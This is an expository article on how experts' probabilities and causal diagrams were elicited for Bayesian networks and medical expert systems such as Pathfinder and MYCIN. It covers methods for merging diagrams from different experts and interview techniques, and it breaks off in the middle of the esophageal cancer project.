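# What eliciting probabilities from experts taught about encoding human judgment in machines

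## What it means to put an expert's judgment into a machine

Expert elicitation is the practice of questioning people who know a field, in a structured way, to obtain numbers or models that a calculation can use. Statisticians, psychologists and computer scientists took it up from the 1970s on, often because a computer program needed knowledge that doctors had but no data set contained. For example, Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes, held more than 14,000 probabilities by 1992, some of them around one in a million. Its builders, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, asked a pathologist for these probabilities because measuring so many frequencies by experiment would have taken too much time and money (*Toward Normative Expert Systems*, 1992).

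Asking an expert for a probability makes sense only on the Bayesian view, which treats probability as a person's degree of belief, based on what that person knows. On the frequentist view, the probability of an event is how often it happens when someone repeats the same experiment many times. A person who is handed a coin will probably give heads a probability of 1/2. If they are then convinced that the coin favors heads, they will give a higher number, although the coin is the same. Both kinds of probability follow the same arithmetic, so a machine can calculate with beliefs exactly as it would with frequencies.

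### Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

Most of that arithmetic concerns conditional probabilities. P(A | disease) stands for the probability of finding A in a patient who has the disease. Doctors usually want the reverse, the probability of the disease in a patient who shows the finding, and Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

P(disease | A) = P(A | disease) × P(disease) / P(A)

Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease. Finding A occurs in 80% of the sick and 20% of the well, and finding B in 70% of the sick and 30% of the well. A patient has both. How likely is the disease? It depends on how the two findings relate to each other. They may be independent given disease status, meaning that once we know whether a patient is sick, A has no bearing on the chance of B. Or B may only repeat A, as when a second clinician copies the first one's observation with some mistakes. If B turns up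 in five of every six patients with A and in one of every six without it, it still occurs in exactly 70% of the sick and 30% of the well. Counting 1,000 patients gives these results:

| Patients | Sick | Well | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those with A | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Those with A and B, findings independent given disease status | 56 | 54 | 51% |
| Those with A and B, B only repeating A | 67 | 150 | 31% |

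An expert could give all five percentages correctly and the machine's probability could still be off by twenty percentage points, because nobody asked how the findings were connected. The percentages matter just as much. If 1% of patients have the disease instead of 10%, two independent findings raise the probability to only about 9%.

A Bayesian network (called a "belief network" in older papers) records both kinds of information. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. The variables and arrows make up the network's structure. In the independent case above, one arrow runs from the disease to A and another from the disease to B. In the copying case, the arrows run from the disease to A and from A to B. The lack of an arrow from the disease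 to B means that B adds nothing about the disease once we know A.

Multiplying the right entries from the tables gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every possible combination of values. The saving can be large. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, uses the example of a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbors Watson and Gibbons each telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The alarm can also respond to earthquakes, which the radio would report. With e for earthquake, b for burglary, a for alarm, n for newscast, and w and g for the two calls, the joint distribution is

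P(e, b, a, n, w, g) = P(e) P(b) P(a | e, b) P(n | e) P(w | a) P(g | a)

Six yes-or-no variables have 64 combinations, so a direct description needs 63 numbers (the 64th follows from the rest), while the network needs 12. The network can also lower the probability of one cause when evidence supports another. With Heckerman's numbers, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary from 1 in 10,000 to about 16 in 10,000. A newscast about an earthquake then lowers it to about 6 in 10,000, because the earthquake would account for the alarm.

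### Beliefs and values

To choose an action using probabilities, a person must also supply utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to someone, scaled so that expected values can guide choices. Decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Heckerman and colleagues describe a pathologist who assigns a probability of 0.9 to mononucleosis, which is benign, and 0.1 to Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that becomes harder to cure with delay. Treatment for Hodgkin's is highly invasive. At these odds, treating now is better than waiting for clearer signs only if the patient considers delayed cancer treatment more than nine times as bad as needless treatment. The pathologist is the authority on the probabilities, but the patient should judge how the two harms compare. Pathfinder's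 builders stopped the program from recommending diagnoses because its recommendations could change significantly when they swapped one patient's utilities for another's. Instead, it listed probabilities and suggested what to examine next. In an informal test, those suggestions hardly changed when the builders substituted a much cruder set of utilities.

Beliefs and values also differ in whether facts can correct them. If a pathologist gives many patients a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, further tests and the course of the illness will show whether about one in ten had it. No test can show that nine to one was the right ratio for a patient's values. People now supply values to machines on a large scale, for instance when their comparisons of AI answers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The older work on probabilities offers plenty of advice on questioning people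 and combining their answers, but some of it may apply only when there is a fact to check the answers against.

### Why early medical AI avoided probability

The first diagnostic programs, in the 1960s and early 1970s, used probability. Their model, which Heckerman and colleagues call simple-Bayes, assumes that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that all findings are independent given the disease. Several of these programs made more accurate diagnoses than experienced physicians. But they covered small areas of medicine, and critics expected the independence assumption to cause more errors as programs grew. One group of investigators did find that accuracy fell significantly as they added findings. Dropping the assumption looked hopeless, because the number of probabilities then grows exponentially with the number of findings. Twenty yes-or-no findings can occur in more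 than a million combinations, and an expert would have to consider all of them for each disease.

MYCIN, a mid-1970s program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections, became the best-known alternative. It was an expert system, a program that reasons from knowledge supplied by specialists, in this case several hundred if–then rules. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a retrospective chapter, MYCIN's builders recall that they tried probability first. They then switched to certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 that experts attached to rules. A certainty factor expresses how much the evidence changes belief in the conclusion, so it is not a probability. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the program combines them as x + y − xy. If Watson's call supports the alarm with 0.5 and Gibbons's with 0.9, the combined factor is 0.95.

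Certainty factors were attractive because they were modular, so an expert could write each rule without thinking about the others, but they still relied on an independence assumption. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that a substantial part of the scheme follows from ordinary probability theory if independence is assumed. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, related certainty factors to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When this ratio, λ, is at least 1, one can read the certainty factor as (λ − 1)/λ.

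In the disease example, finding A has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, which makes its certainty factor 0.75. Finding B has a ratio of 70/30 and a factor of about 0.57. MYCIN's formula combines the factors to give 0.89, which converts back to a ratio of 9.33, exactly 4 × 70/30. The 51% answer comes from this same calculation, which the formula applies even when B only repeats A. Heckerman illustrates the error with news of the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths should count for much less once we learn that they all came from one source, but certainty factors give them the same weight either way.

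The hidden assumption is in one respect stronger than the one the critics had rejected, because it requires findings to be independent both given the disease and given its absence. When many diseases are possible, "absence" is a mixture of all the others, and findings typical of any one of them will tend to occur together rather than independently. Modularity also causes trouble in the Mr. Holmes example, where a rule from "alarm" to "burglary" raises belief in a burglary whenever belief in the alarm rises, even if the reason is an earthquake.

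Most certainty factors also mixed probability with costs and benefits, as MYCIN's builders concede. For example, the rules for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so that the program would not overlook it. That may well be good medicine, but it meant nobody could compare the number with the frequency of the infection. In the project's internal emails from 1976, Bill Clancey, a student on the project, objected that the team had no clear sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. His colleague Jan Aikins worried that "by defining our CF's at all rigorously, we're inviting disagreement" from specialists elsewhere. Specialists can disagree about precise probabilities too, but patient records can help settle those disagreements.

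MYCIN nevertheless worked well. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals between 0 and 1, the recommended therapy changed in none of the cases; with two intervals, it changed in three. This is weaker support for certainty factors than it looks, because one drug often covers many organisms, so the list of suspected organisms could change while the prescription stayed the same. MYCIN's builders doubted that the method would pick the right answer in a field that required a single best diagnosis.

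### Pathfinder's return to probability

Lymph-node pathology is such a field. The Pathfinder project began in 1983 at Stanford University and the University of Southern California, with Bharat Nathwani as its main expert. Its builders knew the objections to simple Bayes and accepted them. Their first version used logical rules that did not represent uncertainty, and its irrelevant questions annoyed Nathwani. The second version used ideas from Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability that assigns degrees of support to sets of hypotheses.

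Nathwani had given two numbers for each pair of disease and finding: how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and how often the finding occurred in people who had it. He kept insisting that the second number was more reliable. Heckerman and colleagues connect this with a general result from psychology that people find it easier to judge an effect given its cause than the reverse. How often a disease produces a symptom is fairly stable, whereas the chance of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common every competing disease is. Bayes' rule also requires the second kind of number. The team switched the program to simple Bayes without telling Nathwani, who ran several cases and exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

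This informal trial, judged only by one man's impression, started the team's return to probability. Several years later, *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1988) formally compared simple Bayes with the homemade Dempster–Shafer method and with "odds-likelihood" updating, a close relative of MYCIN's certainty factors. All three methods used the same probabilities from the expert and differed only in how they combined them.

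Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other pathologists had referred to the expert, with no diagnosis repeated. A trainee pathologist examined the slides and recorded the findings. The expert worked only from that list, as the program did, and assigned his own probabilities to the diseases. He then saw the three methods' answers in random order, rated each from 0 to 10 for how well it matched his beliefs, and gave his probabilities again. This second set, together with utilities for each possible misdiagnosis, determined the gold standard, the answer the study treated as correct. Heckerman dropped two cases because the expert found the recorded findings confusing and two of the methods had given every disease a belief of zero.

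The study measured the harm from wrong diagnoses in micromorts, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

| Method | Expert's mean rating | Diagnoses matching the gold standard | Average loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Homemade Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

For a patient, using the homemade method instead of simple Bayes would be like accepting an extra 1-in-100 risk of death. That is strong evidence against this method, but not against Dempster–Shafer theory in general, because the team's version counted the prior probabilities repeatedly and ignored evidence against a disease. The evidence against odds-likelihood updating is weaker. It led to the same losses as simple Bayes, and the difference in ratings had a significance level of 0.07, above the usual cutoff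 of 0.05. In five cases the expert preferred it. Heckerman attributes this to simple Bayes counting related findings as separate evidence, which made its probabilities too extreme, while the extra assumption in odds-likelihood updating happened to make its probabilities less extreme.

A larger limit of the study is that the expert who supplied the probabilities also supplied the gold standard, so the scores measure agreement with him rather than success in identifying what patients had. Heckerman did have a "true diagnosis" for each case, from expensive tests, the later course of the illness or an expert's reading of the slides, but used it only to choose and weight the cases. He deliberately left it out of the scoring because he wanted to judge whether a method reached good decisions from the available findings, and a good decision can still turn out badly.

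The independence assumption in simple Bayes was still false for lymph nodes, so over three years the team developed diagrams in which the expert could mark the most important dependencies between findings. In a later trial, the resulting program was at least as accurate as the expert. Heckerman notes that starting with the diagram is practical because people can say which things are independent much more easily than they can assign probabilities to them.

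## Choosing the variables and links, and handling experts who draw them differently

Before an expert can give any probabilities, someone has to decide which variables the network contains and which arrows connect them. Modelers usually do this in rounds. They define the variables, ask about each one's possible causes and effects, draw the arrows, then go over the diagram with the expert and correct it.

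### Defining the variables

A variable is ready for use when two people given all the facts of a case would assign it the same value. Medical terms often fail this test. Pathologists who suspect Hodgkin's disease look for Sternberg-Reed cells and may describe them as "rare". When Heckerman and colleagues asked Pathfinder's experts what this meant, one said one to five cells in any four square centimeters of lymph node, and another said one to ten. If there were seven cells, the two would have entered different findings for the same slide. Four specialists therefore reviewed the features together and argued for their own readings. In most cases they all accepted one definition, and Nathwani chose when they could not agree. A somewhat arbitrary definition does no harm as long as everyone who supplies or uses the probabilities sticks to it.

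Some of the most important variables cannot be observed directly. *Urinary tract infections in children* (Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues, 2022) has a diagram with separate variables for whether a child has an infection, whether the doctor suspects one, and what the laboratory reports. A sample can grow bacteria from the child's skin when there is no infection, and earlier antibiotics can suppress growth when there is one. A single variable called "urinary infection" would have hidden both errors.

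### Asking about causes and effects

In *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (2023), Mascaro, Wu and colleagues usually took one variable at a time and asked experts which others were its direct causes and which its direct effects. Whenever an expert added a variable between two that already had an arrow, the researchers asked whether the old arrow was still necessary. For example, if the virus damages the lungs only by causing inflammation, the arrow straight from virus to damage should be removed once inflammation is in the diagram.

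Experts also pointed out influences that ran both ways. A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so the modelers noted both directions but drew only one. They chose the influence that came first, acted faster or was stronger, depending on the purpose of the model.

People do not always read an arrow as "causes". In *Incorporating expert knowledge when learning Bayesian network structure*, Flores, Nicholson and colleagues (2011) asked a doctor about variables related to heart failure, and he drew an arrow from taking insulin to having diabetes. He meant that a patient who takes insulin must have diabetes, which is how doctors reason when making a diagnosis. With only two variables, a network can represent the same probabilities whichever way the arrow points. The direction matters when there are more variables, or when someone uses the network to predict the effect of a treatment, because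 the doctor's arrow would wrongly imply that stopping a patient's insulin could cure the diabetes.

The same doctor filled in a grid of 26 rows and 26 columns, marking how each variable related to every other. He made entries in 232 of the 676 cells, including 84 direct causal arrows. When the modelers queried an arrow from having had a heart attack to having ever smoked, he called it a misunderstanding. He suspected he had been thinking of people who give up smoking after a heart attack. Mistakes like this are easy to make in a large grid, and someone with no medical training can catch some of them.

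### Similarity networks

Pathfinder was too big for one expert to draw in a single sitting. Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that he and Nathwani wanted to cover more than 60 diseases and 100 features. Even if every feature were independent of the others given the disease, Nathwani would have had to supply almost ten thousand probabilities, and the team also wanted to add dependencies.

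The solution came from watching how Nathwani related findings to diseases. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, his 1990 dissertation, Heckerman (2019) broke the task into comparisons between two diseases at a time. The expert first draws a similarity graph, in which a line joins two diseases that are hard to tell apart. The lines must connect all the diseases, directly or through others. For each line, the expert then draws a small Bayesian network with only the features that help distinguish those two diseases, and any arrows between them. Overlaying the small networks and keeping every arrow gives the structure of the full network.

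The method lets the expert skip most of the comparisons. Suppose the similarity graph for a sore throat joins viral pharyngitis to strep throat, and strep throat to mononucleosis. If the expert leaves a feature out of the first comparison, it must be equally likely in viral pharyngitis and strep throat. If he also leaves it out of the second, it must be equally likely in all three diseases, so he doesn't need to compare viral pharyngitis with mononucleosis. Sixty diseases form 1,770 pairs, but 59 comparisons are enough to connect them. Nathwani completed Pathfinder's structure in about 35 hours.

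The small networks also hold information that the combined diagram loses. An ordinary network needs an arrow between two features even if they are related in one disease and independent in all the others, whereas the small networks show where the relationship matters.

The approach assumes that a patient has exactly one of the diseases, which Heckerman considers a good fit for surgical pathology. He also adapted it for patients with several diseases at once in *Similarity Networks for the Construction of Multiple-Faults Belief Networks* (2013). Builders of expert systems have used similarity networks for other tissues, sleep disorders, eye diseases and the efficiency of gas turbines. However, the method only makes one expert's knowledge easier to draw, and doesn't help when a second expert would draw it differently.

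### Why two diagrams have no average

There is always a number between one expert's probability of 60% and another's 80%, but there is no equivalent midpoint between two different diagrams. The number of possible diagrams also grows quickly with the number of variables, from 3 for two variables to 25 for three, 543 for four and 29,281 for five.

Consider two experts who agree on three yes-or-no variables. One thinks that smoking causes bronchitis, which causes coughing. The other thinks that smoking and bronchitis are separate causes of coughing. A variable with no arrows pointing to it needs one number, a variable with one such arrow needs two, and a variable with two needs four. We could try to merge the diagrams by keeping only the arrows they share, or by keeping only the independence claims they share:

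| Diagram | Arrows | What is independent | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | smoking → bronchitis → cough | smoking and cough, once we know about bronchitis | 5 |
| The other expert | smoking → cough ← bronchitis | smoking and bronchitis | 6 |
| Shared arrows only | bronchitis → cough | smoking and both of the others | 4 |
| Shared independence claims only | all three links | nothing | 7 |

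Keeping only the arrow that both experts drew produces a diagram in which smoking has nothing to do with coughing, which both experts reject. A missing arrow is usually a stronger claim than an arrow, because it rules out a dependence that an arrow would only allow. The two experts have no independence claim in common, so a diagram consistent with both of their views needs all three links and more numbers than either expert's own diagram.

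Counting differences between diagrams can mislead in a similar way. A common measure is edit distance, the number of arrows you must add, delete or reverse to turn one diagram into the other. Our two experts are two edits apart. But Flores and colleagues point out that reversing a single arrow can change A → B → C into A → B ← C, which is a very different account of what causes what.

In *Finding Consensus Bayesian Network Structures*, Peña (2011) worked out the approach based on shared independence claims. His consensus diagram contains only independence claims that all the experts share, and it needs the fewest numbers of any diagram that meets this condition. He proved that there can be more than one consensus diagram. In his example, two experts each draw three arrows between four variables, and two diagrams with five arrows tie. He also proved that finding a consensus diagram is NP-hard,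 which means that no known method does it quickly for every large set of diagrams.

Peña therefore used a shortcut that Matzkevich and Abramson had proposed in the 1990s. The shortcut is to put the variables in some order, redraw each expert's diagram so that all arrows follow that order, and keep every arrow from the redrawn versions. He found errors in their procedures for redrawing the diagrams and corrected them. The order greatly affects the result, and finding the best one is also NP-hard. In his preliminary experiments, the best order almost never matched the order in any expert's diagram, so the merged diagram may have arrows that contradict every expert's account of what causes what. This doesn't matter if a program only uses the diagram to calculate probabilities, but the experts may no longer recognize their own knowledge in the diagram.

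Consulting more experts can make the consensus diagram more complex. Each new expert's diagram can remove independence claims from the set that all the experts share, but it can never add any. As that set shrinks, the consensus diagram gains arrows and its probability tables grow. It can then require too many probabilities to be practical, which is the problem that drove early medical AI away from probability.

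Experts' networks are hard to combine even when the experts draw the same diagram. Peña cites a 1999 result by Pennock and Wellman that no way of combining the networks can satisfy certain reasonable conditions and also always keep the structure the experts agreed on. Simple averaging, for example, can lose that structure. Suppose two experts both consider smoking and bronchitis independent. One thinks that 90% of a clinic's patients smoke and 90% have bronchitis, and the other thinks that both figures are 10%. On average they expect half the patients to smoke and half to have bronchitis, so under independence 25% should have both. But the first expert expects 81% to have both and the second expects 1%, which averages to 41%. The averaged probabilities make smoking evidence for bronchitis, although neither expert believes that it is, because meeting a smoker makes it more likely that the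 first expert is right about the clinic. Peña instead settles the structure first and then fits the combined probabilities to it, which keeps the agreed diagram but loses some of the information in the averaged probabilities.

### Letting experts work on the diagram together

Formulas for merging diagrams treat each one as final, but in a discussion an expert can learn why a colleague left out an arrow and change their mind. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested BARD, a web application for such discussions that they had built for a US intelligence research program. It is based on the Delphi technique, in which people answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers and revise their own. Members of a BARD team choose variables, draw arrows, enter probabilities and write a report. At each step they must publish their own version before they can see anyone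 else's. The team then adopts the version with the highest rating, or a facilitator puts together a joint one.

The researchers randomly assigned 256 people, mostly recruited through a university, to 25 BARD teams or to a control group of 58 who worked alone with ordinary office software. Two of the three problems tested kinds of reasoning that certainty factors had handled badly. "Kernel Error" involved competing causes, as with Mr. Holmes's burglary and earthquake, and "Cyberattack" involved related pieces of evidence. Markers awarded points for correct probabilities and for the reasons people gave.

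| Problem | BARD teams, mean points | Individuals, mean points | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 7.4 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 18 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 16 |

These differences are 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4 times the standard deviation of the control group's scores for the three problems (Glass' Δ), and researchers usually call 0.8 large. But the two conditions differed in several ways. BARD users had teammates, network software, different training and a report template, and no teams worked without BARD. About half the participants in each condition dropped out over the five weeks. The problems also came with the correct probabilities and suited Bayesian networks, so we can learn little from the result about what happens when experts disagree about an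 open question.

Korb and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment from the same project that looked only at structure. Participants chose variables and arrows for a problem, then saw other diagrams that supposedly came from their group but that the researchers had selected in advance from earlier participants' work. They rated these diagrams and revised their own. The revised and top-rated diagrams were better than the first attempts, with effect sizes between 0.5 and 1.3. People can evidently recognize and adopt a better structure when they see one, but a real group might not have such a useful set of diagrams.

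When Mascaro and colleagues began the COVID-19 project in early 2020, they had no correct model to check theirs against. There were no large public data sets on patients, and the first studies often conflicted. They spoke with 35 experts by video for a total of 126 hours, mostly in seven two-hour workshops. The modelers brought a draft based on published research, so that the experts had something to criticize, and then revised it with them. At first they also sent surveys about disputed points, but these worked badly because the experts often felt that the answers depended on details the questions left out.

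After the workshops, the modelers checked the diagrams in one-on-one meetings. Eleven of these meetings reviewed a diagram from a workshop, and ten were with experts who had not helped develop it. Their approval is useful evidence that the diagram had no obvious errors, but it is weaker evidence than if they had drawn the same diagram from scratch, since people who see a plausible draft first may not think of alternatives.

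The team reports a high degree of consensus except on the immune system, which was "a complex and contentious topic". After considerable work, they decided that much of the detail might be unnecessary for diagnosis and prognosis, and they set the immune model aside. They listed smaller disputes alongside the two diagrams they published, one for the infection of the lungs and airways and one for complications. Where experts disagreed only about how strong an influence was, the modelers kept the arrow and left its strength to be set in the probability tables. These are sensible ways to finish a model, but the published diagrams show agreement partly because the team left out the most disputed subject.

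The childhood urinary infection project had an easier task because many of the causal links were uncontroversial, so Ramsay and colleagues used a moderated discussion instead of a full Delphi process. A small core team drafted the diagram, and specialists in emergency medicine, microbiology, kidney disease and other fields corrected it. The final diagram had 29 variables. To turn it into a working program, the team merged some variables, split others and dropped a rare route of infection through the bloodstream. The resulting network had 36 variables.

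The experts agreed on the diagram but differed widely on some of the numbers. Eight of them estimated how readily various bacteria cause an infection compared with *E. coli*, the most common cause. For the Gram-positive group, their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 2.75 times as readily. An agreed structure at least shows where such a disagreement is and which conclusions it affects.

The team tested the network on 431 suspected infections. Its AUC for predicting whether the laboratory would grow *E. coli* was 0.86. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a good result, but it concerns the laboratory's report and not the infection itself. The network estimated that 68% of the children were truly infected, which was also the average of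 the experts' guesses. When the researchers varied the relevant probabilities by 20% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 44% to 87%. The AUC therefore does little to confirm the part of the diagram about true infection, which matters most to the child.

### Comparing experts' diagrams with data

Given enough patient records, a program can search for a structure that fits them well without using too many arrows, which seems to offer a neutral way to check an expert's diagram. Flores and colleagues tried this with survey answers from 14,456 people in four US states. Without the expert's input, the program produced diagrams with about 64 arrows, compared with his 84. On average, these diagrams violated about 71 of the relationships he had given. When the researchers set the program to give his statements 99% confidence, its diagrams still violated about 67, most of them direct causal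 arrows.

The expert may have been right about some of these. The search involves chance, so the researchers ran it 30 times. Only 15 arrows appeared every time, and for 24 pairs of variables, arrows in both directions were common. The survey had no dates for past events and no variable for heart failure itself, and the researchers found that the diagrams made no sense as accounts of what causes what. Part of the trouble is unavoidable, because diagrams with different arrows can fit the same observations equally well.

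A much simpler kind of expert knowledge, the time order of the variables, helped more. The researchers sorted most of the variables into background facts (such as age and sex), past illnesses, and current health, and told the program that later groups could not cause earlier ones. This rule reduced the average number of times the learned diagrams broke the time order from 48 to less than 10 in every case. Adding the expert's detailed arrows as well changed little. He preferred the resulting diagram in most of the places where it differed, but this is weak evidence because the diagram included his own opinions. The researchers suggest asking for the time order before asking about individual pairs of variables, which also saves the expert a lot of work.

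*Lung Cancer Detection Using Bayesian Networks* (Henriksen, Van Daalen and colleagues, 2025) compares how well diagrams drawn by experts and diagrams learned from data predict lung cancer. The data covered 9,940 Danish patients examined for suspected lung cancer, of whom 2,505 had it. Three clinicians, from oncology, lung medicine and biochemistry, agreed on one diagram that linked the disease to age, sex, smoking and 20 blood tests. An algorithm learned eight others from versions of the data with different amounts missing and different cutoffs for the blood tests. The researchers then used the patient data to fill in the probability tables for every diagram.

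All the networks did about equally well, with AUCs of roughly 0.74 to 0.76. An earlier machine learning model had reached 0.77 on the same patients. With no values deleted, the learned diagrams scored 0.756 under both sets of cutoffs, and the clinicians' diagram scored 0.735 and 0.748. The researchers did not consider differences of this size significant. They had also used the AUC to choose the learned structures, which gives those structures a small advantage.

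The clinicians' diagrams differed a good deal from the algorithm's, though they largely matched on which variables had a direct link to lung cancer. The algorithm left out many of the arrows that the clinicians drew from age, sex and smoking to the blood tests, and it linked blood tests that the clinicians had left separate. For example, all eight of the algorithm's diagrams joined the white blood cell count to the neutrophil count. Neutrophils are a type of white blood cell, so the two counts rise together without one causing the other.

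The two diagrams probably score similarly because they agree about the direct links to cancer. When most of a patient's test results are available, arrows far from the disease barely affect its probability. For a program that only has to rank patients by risk, the learned diagram is good enough and takes less work to update. The AUC doesn't measure whether the arrows in either diagram point the right way, which someone would need to know to predict what happens to a patient who stops smoking.

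## Asking experts for probabilities

Once everyone has agreed on a diagram, the experts have to supply the numbers for its probability tables. Many have never put a number on what they know. When simply asked for one, they tend to start from whatever comes to mind first, such as a recent case or last year's figure, and adjust it too little.

### The interview

In the 1970s, decision analysts, who help companies and governments with difficult choices, developed an interview to deal with this. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975) described how their group at the Stanford Research Institute questioned people in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) sets out the interview in detail. It has five phases: motivating the expert, defining the quantity, conditioning, encoding and verifying.

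The interviewer begins by explaining the task and looking for reasons the expert might skew their answers. A product manager, for instance, may give a low sales forecast because the company will treat it as a commitment. The interviewer can point out that a probability distribution covers all possible sales figures and does not commit the manager to any of them.

Next, the interviewer and the expert define the quantity as carefully as they would a network's variables, so that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking what the question meant. The expert should also choose the unit, because if the interviewer talks in millions of dollars when the true figure is probably in the billions, the estimate is usually too low.

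Conditioning means getting the expert to think beyond the first facts that come to mind. The interviewer asks the expert to imagine that a particular extreme result has happened and to explain how it came about. People can explain something fairly easily once they suppose it is a fact, and explaining it can bring up possibilities they had left out, such as a major strike.

They turn to numbers only after this. For next year's sales, the interviewer names a figure, finds the expert's probability that sales will fall below it, and repeats this for five to ten figures in no particular order. The interviewer plots the answers out of the expert's sight, because an expert who sees the points may adjust later answers to make a smooth curve. Starting with the median, the figure that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of, is a mistake because later answers tend to stay too close to it,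 which makes the distribution too narrow. In the last phase, the interviewer shows the expert the finished curve and explains what it implies. If the expert doesn't believe it, they go back to an earlier phase.

### Extending the conversation

A probability can be hard to judge because it depends on something else the expert doesn't know. Suppose we ask an oncologist how likely it is that a patient with cancer of the esophagus can swallow only liquids. That depends on the length of the tumor. The oncologist could try to weigh up all the possible lengths mentally, or could say how common each length is and how likely the problem is at that length. With made-up numbers:

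| Tumor length | Share of patients | Chance of swallowing only liquids | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 cm | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 to 10 cm | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Over 10 cm | 30% | 60% | 18% |

The machine adds up the last column and gets 35%. An oncologist who answered directly might have pictured a typical patient with a medium-sized tumor and said 30%. Some statisticians call this extending the conversation, because it brings in a variable that the original question left out. In symbols, it is

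P(only liquids) = Σ P(only liquids | length) × P(length)

where Σ means adding up over all the lengths. In a 1972 version of their paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, Spetzler and Staël von Holstein recommended building such conditions into the model because "our minds deal ineffectively in combining uncertain quantities". But the method helps only if the expert knows the parts better than the whole, and here it replaces one question with five (the third share follows from the other two).

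Each arrow in a Bayesian network makes the probabilities of one variable depend on the value of another, so its builders can end up with thousands of conditional questions to ask experts. The Stanford group had designed its interview for the few quantities that mattered most to a decision, so it could spend a long time on each.

### Ways of asking for a single probability

Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, reviewed the main ways of getting a probability from an expert. In the quickest, the expert marks a point on a line from 0 to 100, perhaps with a few labels in between, and the interviewer measures its position. People understand this immediately and can think in proportions instead of exact numbers. However, they tend to favor the middle of the line and to space marks neatly when they put several on the same line. An ordinary line is also too coarse to separate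 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

Interviewers can instead ask for a frequency, such as how many of 100 patients like this one will be able to swallow only liquids. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage favored this format, arguing that people keep track of how often things happen without much effort. The format also makes some mistakes easier to notice. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Most people get it right when asked how many of 100 women like Linda belong to each group.

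The probability wheel lets experts give a probability without stating a number. It is a disk with an orange sector, a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer asks whether the event is more or less likely than the disk stopping with the pointer on orange, and resizes the orange sector until the expert can't say which is more likely. The orange share of the disk is then the expert's probability. Staël von Holstein and Matheson advise starting with a sector that is much too small and then one that is much too large, so that the first choices are easy. They preferred the wheel because most people found it hard to state probabilities directly, and many of those who liked doing so turned out to have little confidence in their numbers. The wheel also shows the chance that the event won't happen. But it is slow, and it works best between 10% and 90% because very small sectors look alike.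 Renooij adds that an expert may realize how the wheel works and just estimate how much of the disk is in each color.

Gambles, which researchers also use to measure utilities, work in a similar way. In one version, the expert chooses between a sure sum of money and a bet that pays $10,000 if a patient's tumor is longer than 6 cm and $1 if it is not. The interviewer changes the sure sum until the expert has no preference. If that happens at $3,000, the probability p follows from

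3,000 = 10,000 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

which gives about 30%. The trouble is that a cautious expert who believes the chance is 30% might settle for $2,000, and the formula would then give 20%. The other version gets around this by offering two bets with the same prizes, such as a two-week holiday for winning and a chocolate bar for losing. One bet depends on the tumor, and the other has a chance of winning that the interviewer sets. When the expert has no preference between them, the two chances must be equal, whatever the expert's attitude to risk. Both versions are hard to learn and take a lot of time.

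### Two oncologists and 4,000 probabilities

In *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (2002), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues describe trying several of these methods in a project at the Netherlands Cancer Institute to build a system that helps choose treatments for esophageal cancer. The system's network had more than 70 variables and needed more than 4,000 probabilities.

Published studies supplied almost none of the probabilities the network required. For example, a paper might report that 70% of patients with the disease smoke, when the researchers needed the chance that a smoker develops the disease. The institute treated only about 80 such patients a year, too few to estimate thousands of probabilities, so the researchers kept its records for testing the network. The probabilities therefore had to come from two oncologists, who had little or no experience of expressing what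 they knew as probabilities.

At first the researchers wrote the questions in mathematical notation:

P(Passage = liquid | Circumference = circular, Shape = polypoid, Length > 10 cm)

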